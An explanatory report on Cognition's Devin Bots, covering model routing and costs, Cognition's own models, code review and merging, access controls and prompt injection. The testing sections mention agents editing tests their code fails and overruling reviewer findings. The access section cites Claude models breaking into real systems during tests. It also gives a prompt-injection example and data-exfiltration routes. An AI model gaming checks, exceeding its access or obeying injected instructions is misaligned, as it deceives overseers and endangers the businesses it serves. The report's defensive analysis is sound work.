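Two colleagues may also answer that question differently. Cognition is gradually introducing a rule that Devin takes instructions in a Slack session only from people the session has been shared with. When anyone else replies, Devin offers to share the session with them. The rule keeps strangers from redirecting the work, but it doesn't settle whose answer the Bot follows when the designer and the head of sales both have access and disagree. Neither Cognition's launch entry for Bots nor Shao's report gives an order of priority. The Bot might follow the latest message, follow the first, or ask. It might also save both answers as notes, and an agent that wasn't part of the conversation could act on the conflicting notes weeks later.

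The same two accounts don't mention what a Bot does if nobody answers. It can set a reminder to ask again and give its agents other work in the meantime. In the Android project, a question about sign-in would hold up the cart, order history and notifications, but agents could still build the product list and product page, about five hours of work. After that, the Bot would have to wait or guess. Undoing a guess could take little work if it concerns the color of a button, but a lot if three other pieces depend on it.

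If someone answers Devin's question late by tagging it in a Slack thread whose session is too old to resume, Devin starts a new session. It can read the thread, but it may not have the unfinished reasoning that led to the question. A team can avoid much of this by using the Bot's instructions to name one person who settles disagreements and to state which choices the Bot may make alone after a day without a reply.

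## How a Bot chooses AI models and spends its budget

A Bot uses different AI models for different jobs, which is called *model routing*. Shao reports that it selects suitable models for planning, design, computer use (operating a program through its screen, as a person would) and other parts of a project, and uses faster, cheaper ones for routine code. In the shop's Android project, a strong model might work out the checkout rules while a cheaper one writes the order-history screen.

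Cognition isn't tied to one AI lab's models. Its May 2026 funding announcement, *More Devins in More Places*, says the company tests models on more than 100 categories of software engineering task. Customers see little of how it uses the results, and Amplifying, which tracks coding agents, notes that Cognition does not fully disclose which models Devin uses.

### Why the price of a model can mislead

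Labs charge for each token a model reads or writes. A coding agent reads far more than it writes, because the harness resends the earlier conversation to the model at every step. Labs can keep this text in a processed form, called a *cache*, and charge less for reading it again.

Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) compares two Anthropic models on FrontierCode, Cognition's benchmark for judging whether a code change is good enough to merge. On a typical task, Fable 5.1 read about 3 million cached tokens and 70,000 new tokens, and wrote 21,000 tokens.

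| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| List price per million output tokens | $50 | $25 |
| Output, per task | $1.07 | $0.66 |
| New input, per task | $0.84 | $0.54 |
| Cached input, per task | $0.77 | $2.31 |
| Total per task | $2.68 | $3.51 |

Fable 5.1 costs twice as much per output token but about 24% less per task. It needs fewer tokens to do the same work, and Anthropic charges half as much for its cached input. Cognition therefore prefers to compare models by cost per completed task, which is also more useful to a Bot's owner.

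Paying for more thinking doesn't always help either. Fable 5.1 scores best on FrontierCode at medium effort. At higher settings, its changes pass more often but also include more unrequested work, which the benchmark penalizes.

### Devin Fusion

The simplest kind of router sends each request to a cheap model first. If that model fails, the user pays for a stronger model as well. Walden Yan described this problem at a 2026 AI Engineer conference while presenting Devin Fusion, Cognition's system for combining models.

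Fusion, which Cognition announced on June 29, 2026, puts a strong model in charge of planning and difficult decisions. ZenML's *Multi-Model Routing for Cost-Efficient AI Code Generation* (2026) explains that this model hands suitable work to a cheaper "sidekick". Fusion can also switch models mid-session as the work gets harder or easier. In the shipping repair, the strong model could find the faulty comparison, the sidekick could correct it and write the test for a $50 order, and the strong model could check the result. Shao's report doesn't name Fusion, but the routing it describes is similar enough that Bots probably use Fusion or something based on it.

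Cognition advertises "frontier performance for up to 60% less" on its product page, but doesn't say beside the claim what it is comparing against. On its home page, the title of the Fusion announcement also has the cost as 60% lower. The figure in ZenML's summary of the same announcement is 35%, so Cognition probably raised it later.

Published savings vary. The first three rows below come from eesel AI's *Devin Fusion review*, which reproduces Cognition's early measurements. The last row comes from Cognition's August post on Fable 5.1. The August results use a newer version of FrontierCode, so scores are comparable only within a row.

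| Fusion setup | Score | Cost per task | Single model | Score | Cost per task | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.9 | $2.38 | Opus 4.8 | 48.8 | $3.24 | 27% |
| Standard | 47.9 | $2.38 | GPT-5.5 | 44.8 | $3.64 | 35% |
| With Fable 5 | 57.6 | $3.00 | Fable 5 | 57.0 | $5.12 | 41% |
| With Fable 5.1 | 63.2 | $1.43 | Fable 5.1 | 63.6 | $2.68 | 47% |

The original 35% matches the saving against GPT-5.5, which scored lower than Fusion. Fusion saved 27% against Opus 4.8, which was closer to it in quality. The measured saving closest to 60% comes from comparing different models. Fusion with Fable 5.1 cost 59% less than Opus 5 alone. That match may be a coincidence, and a customer already using Fable 5.1 would have saved 47%.

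On December 3, Cognition said that it had since made all Devin sessions up to 40% more cost-efficient. This should make Fusion cheaper too, although 40% is the best case and a typical session may save much less.

### Cognition's own models

Cognition makes its own models to do software engineering at lower cost. It starts with another lab's finished model and improves it with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to success.

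Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-1.7*, introduced a model for long tasks that an agent works on unsupervised, which is also what a Bot needs. They trained it from Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and raised its FrontierCode score from 30.1% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 scored 43.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 46.5%. SWE-1.7 produced about 1,000 tokens a second on hardware from the chip company Cerebras.

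CloudPrice's *SWE 1.7 Lightning* lists a fast version of SWE 1.7 at $2.50 per million input tokens, $1.00 for cached input and $12.50 for output. Its output price is a quarter of Fable 5.1's, but its cached input price is four times as high. If it used the same number of tokens as Fable 5.1 in the example above, the task would cost about $3.40, which is more than with Fable.

In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) presented a successor trained from the larger Kimi K3. Training rewarded low cost directly, using the formula

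*R* = *S* − *λC*

where *S* is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *λ* sets how heavily cost counts. If *λ* were 0.1 per dollar, a successful attempt that cost $2 would earn 0.8, and one that cost $5 would earn 0.5. Each effort level has its own *λ*, so a single model can learn to work quickly at one setting and thoroughly at another.

At medium effort, SWE-2 scored higher than SWE-1.7 and cost 81% less, largely because it explored less code before starting to write. It averaged 53 steps per task, compared with 127 for SWE-1.7. At its best, SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode while costing 64% less.

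SWE-2 Flash followed on November 4. It is about three times as fast as SWE-2 and costs a fifth as much, though it was free until the end of November. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) recommends it for automations, code review, building features and updating documentation, which would cover much of a Bot's routine work. However, Bots may not have it yet, because they run in the cloud and Cognition released it in Devin Desktop and the command-line version.

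| | SWE-1.7 | SWE-2 | SWE-2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launched (2026) | July 8 | September 10 | November 4 |
| Starting model | Kimi K2.7 | Kimi K3 | Inkling-Small |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 42.3% | 50.0% | 45.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.5% | 92.8% | 89.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 7.6% | 27.3% | 20.0% |

Inkling-Small comes from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) gives the model's size as 276 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The model uses only 12 billion of them at a time, which keeps it cheap to run. Cognition stresses that Flash is "fully American" and plans to share it with selected partners who need to run it on their own machines.

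Cognition's models seem to fall behind mainly on hard tasks, which is a good reason to route those to other models. SWE-2 beat Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but scored 27.3% to Fable 5.1's 55.8% on the much harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. A commenter on mekpro's forum thread *SWE-1.7 Reach Near GPT 5.5 and Opus Intelligence* suspected that Cognition's own benchmark, FrontierCode, favors its models, because the company may draw its training data and its tests from the same records of Devin at work. However, SWE-1.7 did not rank first on FrontierCode, and SWE-2's win on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was on an outside test.

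Models can also do worse on unfamiliar tasks. *Introducing SWE-Check* (Feng, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that Cognition and Applied Compute trained to find bugs. It matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on tests that resembled its training but was well behind on other tests. A Bot that uses such a model for code review might get good results in some repositories and poor results in others.

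### What customers pay

Individuals and small teams pay for a plan with a usage quota and can buy credits to go beyond it. A full seat on the Teams plan costs $40 a month, according to Amplifying, so two seats reach the plan's $80 minimum. Large companies pay by the *Agent Compute Unit* (ACU), Cognition's measure of the computing Devin uses.

The review site Wyse described an earlier pricing scheme in which an ACU cost $2.25 on the $20 plan, while teams paid $500 a month for 250 ACUs, or $2 each. Wyse objected that the low entry price hid the real cost. Those rates may no longer apply, but the objection is more relevant to a Bot, which can start work that nobody requested that day.

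In August 2026, *Lenny's Newsletter* ran a piece on one customer's lessons from spending $20,000 on Devin in one month, according to ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026). That amount is 100 times the monthly price of Devin's Max plan. The piece appeared almost three months before Bots launched.

Fable 5 cost $5.84 a task on FrontierCode that month. Even at that price, $20,000 would pay for about 3,400 tasks, or 110 a day. One person could hardly review that many, so the founder's jobs were probably much bigger than the benchmark's. Whether the money was well spent depends on what it produced. Devin fees would come to $10 per merged change if there were 2,000 of them, or $200 if there were 100.

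The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers* reports that large firms are trying to control their AI bills by capping employees' use, switching to smaller models and sending only the hardest requests to the most expensive ones.

### The cost of a merged change

Cognition's cost per task covers only tokens. A customer also pays for the virtual machine and for the time of whoever reviews the code, and pays for failed attempts as well as successful ones. A fuller measure is

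cost per merged change = (model use + machine time + human review) / changes merged.

Suppose, using invented prices, that the shop's Bot has 100 routine changes to make to the Android app. Each attempt with a strong model costs $5 for the model, $0.50 for machine time and $15 for a person's review (15 minutes at $60 an hour). If every attempt succeeds, each merged change costs $20.50. A cheap model costs $1 per attempt, with the same machine and review costs. When the cheap model fails, the strong model redoes the change.

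The result depends on how often the cheap model succeeds and whether automated tests or a reviewer catches its failures. Tests can reject a bad attempt before anyone reads it. If they miss the fault, the reviewer spends 15 minutes on code that the Bot then has to replace, and another 15 on the replacement.

| Cheap model succeeds | Cost per merged change if tests catch failures | Cost per merged change if the reviewer catches them |
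|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | $17.05 | $18.55 |
| 80% | $17.60 | $20.60 |
| 60% | $18.70 | $24.70 |
| 20% | $20.90 | $32.90 |

Suppose an attempt costs *c* with the cheap model and *s* with the strong one, and the cheap model succeeds with probability *p*. Trying the cheap model first then costs *c* + (1 − *p*)*s* on average, which is less than *s* only when *p* is greater than *c*/*s*. When tests catch the failures, only the final version needs a review, so *c* is $1.50 and *s* is $5.50, and the cheap model saves money if it succeeds more than 27% of the time. When the reviewer has to catch the failures, *c* is $16.50 and *s* is $20.50, and the cheap model saves money only if it succeeds more than about 80% of the time.

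This gives Fusion an advantage over a simple router if its strong model checks the sidekick's work, because it can catch some failures that the tests miss before they reach a person. In the same example, the claimed 60% saving would cut the strong model's $5 by $3, which is about 15% of the full $20.50. That share would be smaller for a team that spends much longer reviewing each change.

### Budgets for individual Bots

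Shao reports that customers can give each Bot its own budget and compare that budget with the results the Bot delivers. They would have to choose carefully how to measure those results. Counting merged changes would make a Bot look better for splitting one repair into three pull requests, and it might give no credit to a Bot that monitors the checkout perfectly for a month without changing anything.

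Shao doesn't say what happens when the budget runs out. The Bot might stop immediately, finish the pull requests it has started, ask for more money or switch to cheaper models. If it stopped halfway through the Android project, the shop could have a working sign-in screen and an unfinished checkout. If it switched to cheaper models, it could spend more per merged change, as in the lower rows of the table.

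Stopping would be a more serious problem for a Bot that monitors for faults, because people might not notice that it had stopped. The shop could reduce this risk by using one Bot to build the Android app and another to monitor the checkout, each with its own budget. An expensive month of building would then not reduce the money available for monitoring.

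## How the code is tested, reviewed and merged

A Bot keeps its agents working until their pull requests are ready to merge, and several checks help show whether they are ready. Suppose the online shop asks its Bot to add discount codes to the website's checkout. The table lists five hypothetical faults in the agent's first draft and the check most likely to find each one.

| Fault | Check most likely to find it |
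|---|---|
| The checkout crashes when a customer has no discount code | Automated tests |
| Two orders placed at the same moment can both use a one-time code | AI review |
| The pay button shows the old price until the customer reloads the page | Trial in a browser |
| A $55 order with 10% off pays for shipping, although the shop promises free shipping based on the price before discounts | Human review |
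| The form rejects codes from last year's flyers, which contain a space | Customers' complaints after release |

### Automated tests

The agent runs the shop's tests on its own virtual machine, and CI runs them again on the pull request. Tests are good at catching changes that break existing features. For example, an older test that places an ordinary $60 order now fails because the draft crashes when an order has no discount code, and the agent fixes the crash.

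Tests are weaker on new features, because the agent often writes those tests itself. In this example, the agent assumes that free shipping depends on the price after the discount, so it writes a test in which the $55 order is charged for shipping. The test passes, which makes the mistake look deliberate. An agent can also edit an existing test that its code fails, so reviewers should look closely at any change to existing tests. It helps if someone who knows what the shop promised writes the most important tests before the agent starts.

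Wu told Shao that Bots test their code. Cognition states that a repository's protections apply to Devin just as they do to a human engineer, so if the repository blocks merging when a test fails, Devin can't merge either. People can still mistake a missing result for a pass. Cognition's review tool used to say that all checks had passed when a required one had not yet returned a result. It now shows that check as pending.

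### Devin Review

Devin Review is an AI tool that reviews pull requests. Cognition's *Fast and Comprehensive Code Review, Now in Windsurf* (2026) reports that it reviews hundreds of thousands of them a day. In new accounts, it reviews every pull request from a Devin agent by default, and reviews it again after each change. It groups the changed lines by purpose, explains each group, and lists likely bugs, security problems and questions to investigate.

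In the shop's case, it could notice that the program marks a one-time code as used only after payment, so two orders placed at the same time both get the discount. A test that places one order at a time would miss this. Cognition gives a similar example of a new settings page that crashed for older accounts because they had no saved preferences. A test with a newly created account would probably have passed.

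Devin Review scans for familiar security weaknesses, such as secret keys left in the code or pages that don't check who is requesting them. According to Cognition's *Introducing Security in Devin Review*, it also catches logic flaws that pattern-matching scanners miss, and reviews every pull request as thoroughly as a security engineer would. Cognition would need to compare its reviews with those of security engineers to support the last claim.

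With Auto-Fix, which is on by default in new accounts, the findings go first to the agent that wrote the code. According to Cognition, the agent can then fix the problem, leave it for a person, or reject the finding as invalid. Rejected findings stay in Devin Review's list, but Devin doesn't post them on the pull request. Sending findings to the agent first spares people from reading about bugs it has already fixed, but it also lets the agent overrule its reviewer. If the agent wrongly decides that its one-time codes are safe, a colleague who reads only the GitHub page won't see the objection.

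The AI reviewer might also ask whether the customer should pay for shipping on the $55 order. By default, Devin doesn't post such questions on GitHub either, so someone would have to open Devin Review to see them.

By default, Devin Review shows a green check mark when it finishes a review, even if it found bugs. A team can instead set the check to pass only when no findings remain open, and require it to pass before merging. Automatic reviews stop once a pull request reaches its spending limit, so the last changes to a heavily revised pull request may go unreviewed unless someone starts a review manually. Devin Review also skips files labeled as computer-generated, and the pull request under review can include that label.

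### A trial in the browser

Once the automated tests pass and the agent has dealt with any review comments, it can try the website as a customer would. Users can approve these trials in advance or start one with a button. The agent picks the most important path through the new feature, writes out the steps and sends them to the user, who can correct them. It then enters a discount code in its own browser and continues to payment, recording the screen and adding captions at the key moments. It would probably notice that the pay button still shows the old price, which a test of the underlying calculation would miss.

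Cognition wants the recording to be short enough that a reviewer watches it, thinks "yep, it works" and merges. For wider coverage, the company recommends a project's own tests. A convincing video of a working discount on an $80 order doesn't show what happens to the $55 order. After testing the app, Devin proposes a saved procedure for future tests, and the shop could improve those tests by adding an order just above the free-shipping threshold.

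### Human review, merging and release

A human reviewer may know things that are in neither the code nor the assignment. If the shop's owner reads the pull request, they will immediately notice the shipping charge on the $55 order. Cognition says people should keep making the decisions about architecture, product behavior, tradeoffs and edge cases. One reason, according to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), is that models struggle to infer what users want and to respect unstated constraints. But reviewers skim long changes, and many would miss the problem with simultaneous orders.

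After approval, a person merges the change, or GitHub merges it automatically when the required checks pass. In Devin Review, pressing M on a pull request merges it without asking for confirmation. Merging a stacked pull request also merges every open one below it, though the button first shows how many will be merged.

A merge queue tests each change together with those ahead of it, so it can catch some of the conflicts between agents' changes that Git doesn't detect.

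The new checkout then goes live. A careful team might release it to a few customers first and restore the old version if errors rise. Devin Oncall can investigate any alerts. Rachleff and colleagues report that Devin is now the first to handle most engineering alerts at Reducto, and often opens and tests a repair before calling an engineer. The flyer codes wouldn't trigger an alert, because rejecting an invalid code is normal behavior, so the shop would learn about the problem from customer complaints.

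### Review as the bottleneck

Agents can produce changes much faster than people can read them, and Cognition wrote in May that review and verification were becoming the bottleneck. In November, Anthropic launched a beta of Claude Ship, a set of agents that review pull requests. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) describes the queue of pull requests as the new constraint on software teams.

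*How Cosmos accelerated our AI-native transformation by removing the code review bottleneck* (Utture and Colbert, 2026) describes a code review backlog at Augment Code, where agents write all the code. At one point the company had 1,400 open pull requests, and the median wait for a first comment was 20 hours. Agents now approve low-risk changes and call in people when a decision needs judgment. Code output has tripled since January and bugs per unit of output are falling, but that rate has to fall by two-thirds to keep the total number of bugs level.

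Cognition, Anthropic and Augment all sell products marketed as relieving the review bottleneck, so they have a reason to stress it. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has broader data, from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams as they moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* reports that the median review in this data took more than five times as long, and that pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%. Osmani finds the rise in unreviewed merges the hardest to dismiss, because nobody had decided to stop reviewing.

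### One AI checking another

An AI reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the agent that wrote the code. If both wrongly take "free shipping on orders of $50 or more" to mean the price after discounts, the reviewer will approve the faulty code, and the agent's own test will seem to confirm it.

As an invented example, suppose agents leave 10 faults in every 100 changes, and an AI reviewer normally catches 80% of faults. If half of the faults come from misunderstandings that the reviewer is likely to share, it might catch only 20% of those. A second reviewer using the same model would add little, because it has the same misunderstandings. A different model might catch half of the faults of this kind that the first reviewer missed.

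| Reviewers | Faults left if no misunderstandings are shared | Faults left if half the faults come from shared misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 2 | 5 |
| Two with the same model | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| Two with different models | 0.4 | 2.2 |

Supporters of AI review can reply that a reviewer in a separate session, like the shop's QA Bot, doesn't start from the code author's assumptions. It can also run on another lab's model. *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* (Smith, 2026) gives an example of how much models' results can differ. This is encouraging for teams that combine models, but less so for teams that rely on one. If the listed bugs were real, each model missed most of what the others found, and if they weren't, people had many false alarms to read. One comparison on one set of code can't show how often models share a mistake.

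Cognition is well placed to use different labs' models for writing and reviewing code, but a customer can't easily tell whether the model that reviewed a particular change was really different from the one that wrote it.

Even a different model can't check code against a promise that nobody wrote down. The shop can write its rule in REVIEW.md, a file that Devin Review reads: "Free shipping depends on the price before discounts." That sentence would probably help more with the $55 order than a second AI reviewer would. Teams can also set up custom reviewers (still in beta) that look for one kind of problem, such as changes that could break an older version of the app.

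### Which changes need a person

A team can have a person approve every change or only the risky ones, or it can let changes merge automatically after the machine checks pass. Shao notes that handing a Bot a project means deciding which changes it can make without approval.

Cognition's Autoapprover, also in beta, supports the middle course. It checks whether a pull request does what its author intended, whether it keeps the code easy to maintain, and whether a mistake in it could cause an outage or a security problem. It then approves the change or leaves it for a person. Autoapprover doesn't merge anything itself, but its approval may meet the last condition for an automatic merge.

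Teams can write instructions for Autoapprover, but Cognition warns that these guide its judgment and don't work as exact rules. Changes that must always go to a person belong in a separate list of exclusions. The shop would want its checkout on that list however small the change, since the original shipping bug was a single missing character. Autoapprover reads the team's approval policy from the official version of the code, so an agent can't loosen the policy in the same pull request it wants approved. A pull request that changes the policy always needs a person.

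The time this saves depends on the number of pull requests. The table compares 50 a week with 1,900, which comes from Cognition's usage figures. Each review takes 15 minutes, as in the earlier cost example, and the other numbers are invented. In this example, the machine checks miss a serious fault in 2% of changes, half of these faults are in the riskiest fifth of changes, and human reviewers catch 70% of the serious faults they see.

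| A person reviews | Hours a week, 50 changes | Serious faults released | Hours a week, 1,900 changes | Serious faults released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change | 12.5 | 0.3 | 475 | 11 |
| The riskiest fifth | 2.5 | 0.65 | 95 | 25 |
| None | 0 | 1 | 0 | 38 |

At 50 changes a week, two engineers can read everything in less than a day each. At 1,900, reading everything takes 48 engineers, each reviewing for ten hours a week. Few teams would keep that up, and the reviews would get shorter. Reviewing only the riskiest fifth takes ten engineers, but more than twice as many serious faults get through. The result depends heavily on how well the team picks out risky changes. If 90% of the serious faults were in that fifth, only 14 a week would get through, close to the number with full review.

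Teams can test Autoapprover before relying on it by running it in *shadow mode*, where it posts its verdicts as comments without approving anything. They can then see whether people find serious faults in changes it would have approved. Even if 200 such verdicts contain no mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (3 divided by 200, a common rule for a 95% upper limit). At that rate, a team with 1,900 changes a week that let Autoapprover handle four-fifths of them would get about 23 bad approvals a week. With 50 changes a week, it would get fewer than one.

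### Studies of agents' pull requests

Most research on agents' pull requests uses public repositories, where the outcome of each pull request is visible. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2025) presented AIDev, a dataset of more than 456,000 pull requests by five coding agents, including Devin, in 61,000 repositories. The agents often worked faster than people, but their code was structurally simpler and projects accepted their pull requests less often. The models behind all five agents have improved a lot since then.

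Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, examined about 33,000 agent pull requests. Projects merged documentation and build changes most often, and bug fixes and performance improvements least often. Rejected pull requests tended to be larger, touch more files and fail the project's automated checks. The researchers also studied 600 of these in detail to find out why they were rejected. Some duplicated other work, added features that nobody wanted or never got a serious response from a reviewer, problems that better code would not have fixed. A Bot that looks for its own work, as the Software Factory template does, could easily run into the same problems.

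More recently, in October 2026, Amplifying collected 500 public pull requests credited to Devin from 201 repositories. It took up to 100 of the newest search results from each of five 28-day periods, so the sample is neither random nor complete. The sample is useful for looking at individual examples, but Amplifying doesn't calculate an acceptance rate from it.

Amplifying's separate counts include a merge rate, and an earlier version of the same page has figures for comparison. The merge rates cover all the public Devin pull requests that Amplifying counted over eight weeks. The other rows come from samples of 120 merged pull requests, and the samples' dates overlap.

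| | August 2026 version | October 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pull requests merged | 60.3% of 63,599 | 70.4% of 83,590 |
| Merged after review by another person | 13.3% | 18.3% |
| The same, in company-owned or more popular repositories | 32% | 51.6% |
| Merged with a change to a test file | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Median time to merge | 22 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Median time to merge with human review | 13.4 hours | 1.8 hours |

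The rise in the merge rate is too large to be chance, but it may not reflect better code. Each person in the later count opened about ten pull requests on average, so a few busy users can change the rate. The apparent speedup in human review is much less certain because, in samples of 120, the percentages correspond to only 16 reviewed pull requests for the earlier version and 22 for the later one.

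More than 80% of the merged pull requests in the later sample had no review by another person, but someone may still have read them. Devin can open a pull request under its user's name, and GitHub doesn't let people formally review their own pull requests. If the user reads Devin's change carefully and then merges it, the pull request still counts as unreviewed. Many public repositories are also personal projects with no colleague to review the code. The counts exclude companies' private repositories, where most paid work probably happens.

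A merge also doesn't show that the code was correct, as Amplifying points out. The shop's discount codes would count as a success once merged, even if customers complained the next day. The Faros data give some reason for concern about later defects, since incidents per pull request rose 242.7%, to about 3.4 times the earlier level, as teams moved to high AI use. That figure covers every kind of AI assistance, and other things may have changed in those teams at the same time. A team with a Bot can get a more relevant answer by tracing each incident and each reverted change back to its pull request, then comparing the pull requests a person approved with those Autoapprover approved.

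## Access limits, isolation and audit records

An agent can do harm before it submits code for testing and review, for instance by running a command that deletes a shop's orders or by sending the shop's customer list to a stranger. Companies reduce this risk by limiting what a Bot can access, and they keep records so they can trace what happened if something goes wrong.

The table lists Cognition's main controls. The company describes some specifically for Bots and others for Devin in general. The general ones probably cover Bots too, but customers should check Cognition's separate page on Bot access and security.

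| Control | Harm it is meant to prevent | Described for |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cloud computers | An agent uses keys it finds on an engineer's laptop | Bots |
| Limits on repositories and tools | An agent changes code or reads data unrelated to its job | Bots |
| Network rules | An agent sends private data to an outsider | Bots |
| Message screening | Someone tricks an agent with a malicious message | Devin |
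| Single sign-on | A former employee keeps giving instructions | Devin |
| Roles | An employee changes settings that someone else should control | Devin |
| Dedicated deployment | Private data passes through shared systems | Devin |
| Audit logs | Nobody can trace a harmful change | Devin |

### Separate computers

An engineer's laptop usually holds saved passwords and keys to the company's servers, and an agent running on it can often read whatever the engineer can. Wu told Shao that Cognition keeps Bots away from these credentials by running them on separate cloud computers.

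This doesn't protect the keys people give a Bot. The shop's Bot, for example, has to log in to the payment company to test a payment. Devin stores passwords and keys as *secrets*. According to Cognition, all members of an organization can use its shared secrets in their sessions and, by default, change or delete them. Personal secrets work only in their owner's sessions. Devin can also save a browser login so later sessions start signed in.

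If the shop saved the owner's login to the live payment account, an agent could issue real refunds even from an isolated computer. With a login for the payment company's test system, the Bot could run the same checks without moving real money. For cloud services such as Amazon's, Cognition also supports short-lived credentials, which a thief could use only briefly.

A cloud session can also request permission to run commands or edit files on a user's own computer. Cognition states that the user has to approve each action, but someone who has approved 50 harmless actions may not read the next request carefully.

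Isolation also depends on correct configuration. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real systems during supposedly simulated tests because a misconfiguration had given the models internet access.

### Limits on repositories and tools

Administrators set which repositories and tools each Bot can access, according to Shao. A Bot that builds an Android app, for example, needs the app's repository but not the payroll code. These limits can fail if a permitted repository gives indirect access to a forbidden one. A Bot that can't change a shop's checkout code might still be able to change the script that deploys it.

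Administrators can combine several limits in a *security profile*. According to Cognition's *Security Profiles*, a Bot can have a profile that applies to the sessions it starts. The shop should check that the same limits cover the Bot's own conversation, because the Bot reads complaints there.

A profile can make repository access read-only and limit which outside tools an agent can use through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a standard way to connect AI models to other programs. By default, sessions can use any MCP connection installed in the organization. If the shop connected its customer database for a data analyst, an agent choosing colors for the Android app might be able to query it too.

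Profiles can be recommended or mandatory. A more specific profile can replace a recommended one, but can only tighten a mandatory one. If the shop has a mandatory profile for the whole company and a second profile for its QA Bot, the second can add restrictions to the first but not remove any.

| | Company profile | QA Bot's profile | Result for the QA Bot's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | Test shop, GitHub, code library site | Test shop, GitHub, analytics service | Test shop, GitHub |
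| Outside tools | Linear, PagerDuty | Linear, customer database | Linear |
| Repositories | Read and write | Read only | Read only |

If the company profile were only recommended, only the QA Bot's profile would apply, and its agents could reach the analytics service and the customer database. In either case, an agent can't get around its limits by starting another session, because the same rules apply to the new session.

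### Network rules

A profile's network policy lists the addresses a session may contact and blocks all others. It covers typed commands, the browser and software installation. If an agent tried to upload the customer list to an unlisted website, the connection would fail. Shao reports that these controls are meant to work even when a model follows malicious instructions. They can do so because they don't rely on the model's judgment.

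Data can still leave through a permitted address. Anyone can open a GitHub account, so a rule that allows GitHub may also allow uploads to a stranger's repository. Permitted MCP tools work regardless of the address list, so an agent could copy customer data into a ticket that outsiders can read. A missing dot in the list can also allow unintended addresses. In Cognition's format, an asterisk stands for any characters, so `*myshop.com` would also allow `notmyshop.com`, while `*.myshop.com` would not.

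When the policy blocks an address, Devin can ask for access, and a person can add the address for that session. A mandatory profile limits what people can add this way. A session keeps the rules it had when it last started or woke up, so changes to a profile don't immediately affect agents that are already working. If an administrator removes a website from the profile at noon, an agent that has been running since morning can still use the site until its session next sleeps and wakes.

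A mandatory network policy has two exceptions. The builds that prepare Devin's machines, for example by installing software, can have looser rules or none. And when a customer runs sessions on its own machines through Devin Outposts, Cognition passes on the list of permitted addresses, but the customer has to enforce it. If the customer misses this step, its sessions could run with no network limits.

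### Sign-in, roles and dedicated deployment

With *single sign-on*, employees use Devin through their company account, so the company can cut off someone who leaves by closing that account. Cognition can also remove departed users automatically and restrict its web app to certain network addresses. These measures may not cover text messages, which Bots also accept, so a thief with an employee's unlocked phone might be able to instruct a Bot without signing in to the company account.

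According to Cognition, programs can start Devin sessions with either a personal access token, which has the permissions of the person who created it, or a *service user*, a software account that gets its permissions from an assigned role. A service user is usually the better choice for a job that runs for months, because its access doesn't change when an employee is promoted or leaves.

Devin has three default roles that limit what people can do. Members can start sessions, administrators can also manage settings and connections, and users with the third role can only ask questions about the code and read its documentation. Enterprise customers can define additional roles.

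A Bot can undermine these roles if it has more access than the person instructing it. For example, a designer who isn't allowed to change the checkout code could ask a shared Bot that has that access to change it. Computer scientists call a program that can be misused this way a *confused deputy*. The Bot could prevent this by checking what each requester is allowed to do. Otherwise, the shop should share a Bot only with people allowed to do everything it can do.

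Large customers can also get a *dedicated deployment*, a separate installation of Devin with private connections to their internal systems. Customers on one enterprise plan can encrypt stored data with their own key. Both measures reduce the risk that an outsider intercepts or reads the data, but an agent can damage an internal system just as easily over a private connection.

### Prompt injection

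A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text. *Prompt injection* exploits this by placing instructions in text that the model will read. The monitoring software company Datadog calls it *indirect* prompt injection when the instructions are in data that the agent retrieves with a tool, such as a web page.

A customer's complaint about shipping might end with an instruction to include the shop's unreleased discount codes in the reply. A support worker would ignore the instruction, and a model usually would too, but it might occasionally follow it as part of its task.

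A Bot is more exposed than a short task because it reads far more. If each item it reads has a probability *q* of containing an instruction that works, the chance of at least one success in *n* items is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000, an invented figure. An agent that reads 20 files and messages to fix one bug has a 0.2% chance of following a malicious instruction. A Bot that reads 300 messages, tickets and web pages a day has a 59% chance within 30 days. The formula treats each attempt as independent, but an attacker who knows that a Bot reads the shop's support form can keep trying and learn from the Bot's replies, so the real risk is higher.

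A Bot's memory and its role as a manager add to the problem. If the Bot saves a malicious instruction as a note, deleting the original complaint doesn't remove the note, and a session weeks later may follow it. The Bot might also copy the instruction into an assignment, where it looks legitimate to the agent that receives it. People are less likely to notice any of this when they aren't supervising the work. By default, Devin runs code, browses the web and manages secrets without asking for approval of each action, according to *Devin Agent Security Risks*, an assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI.

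In August 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported prompt injection weaknesses in Devin. Cognition now offers network rules and a screening service that address this kind of attack. Its descriptions of these features don't mention Rehberger's report, so we can't tell from them whether the weaknesses he found remain.

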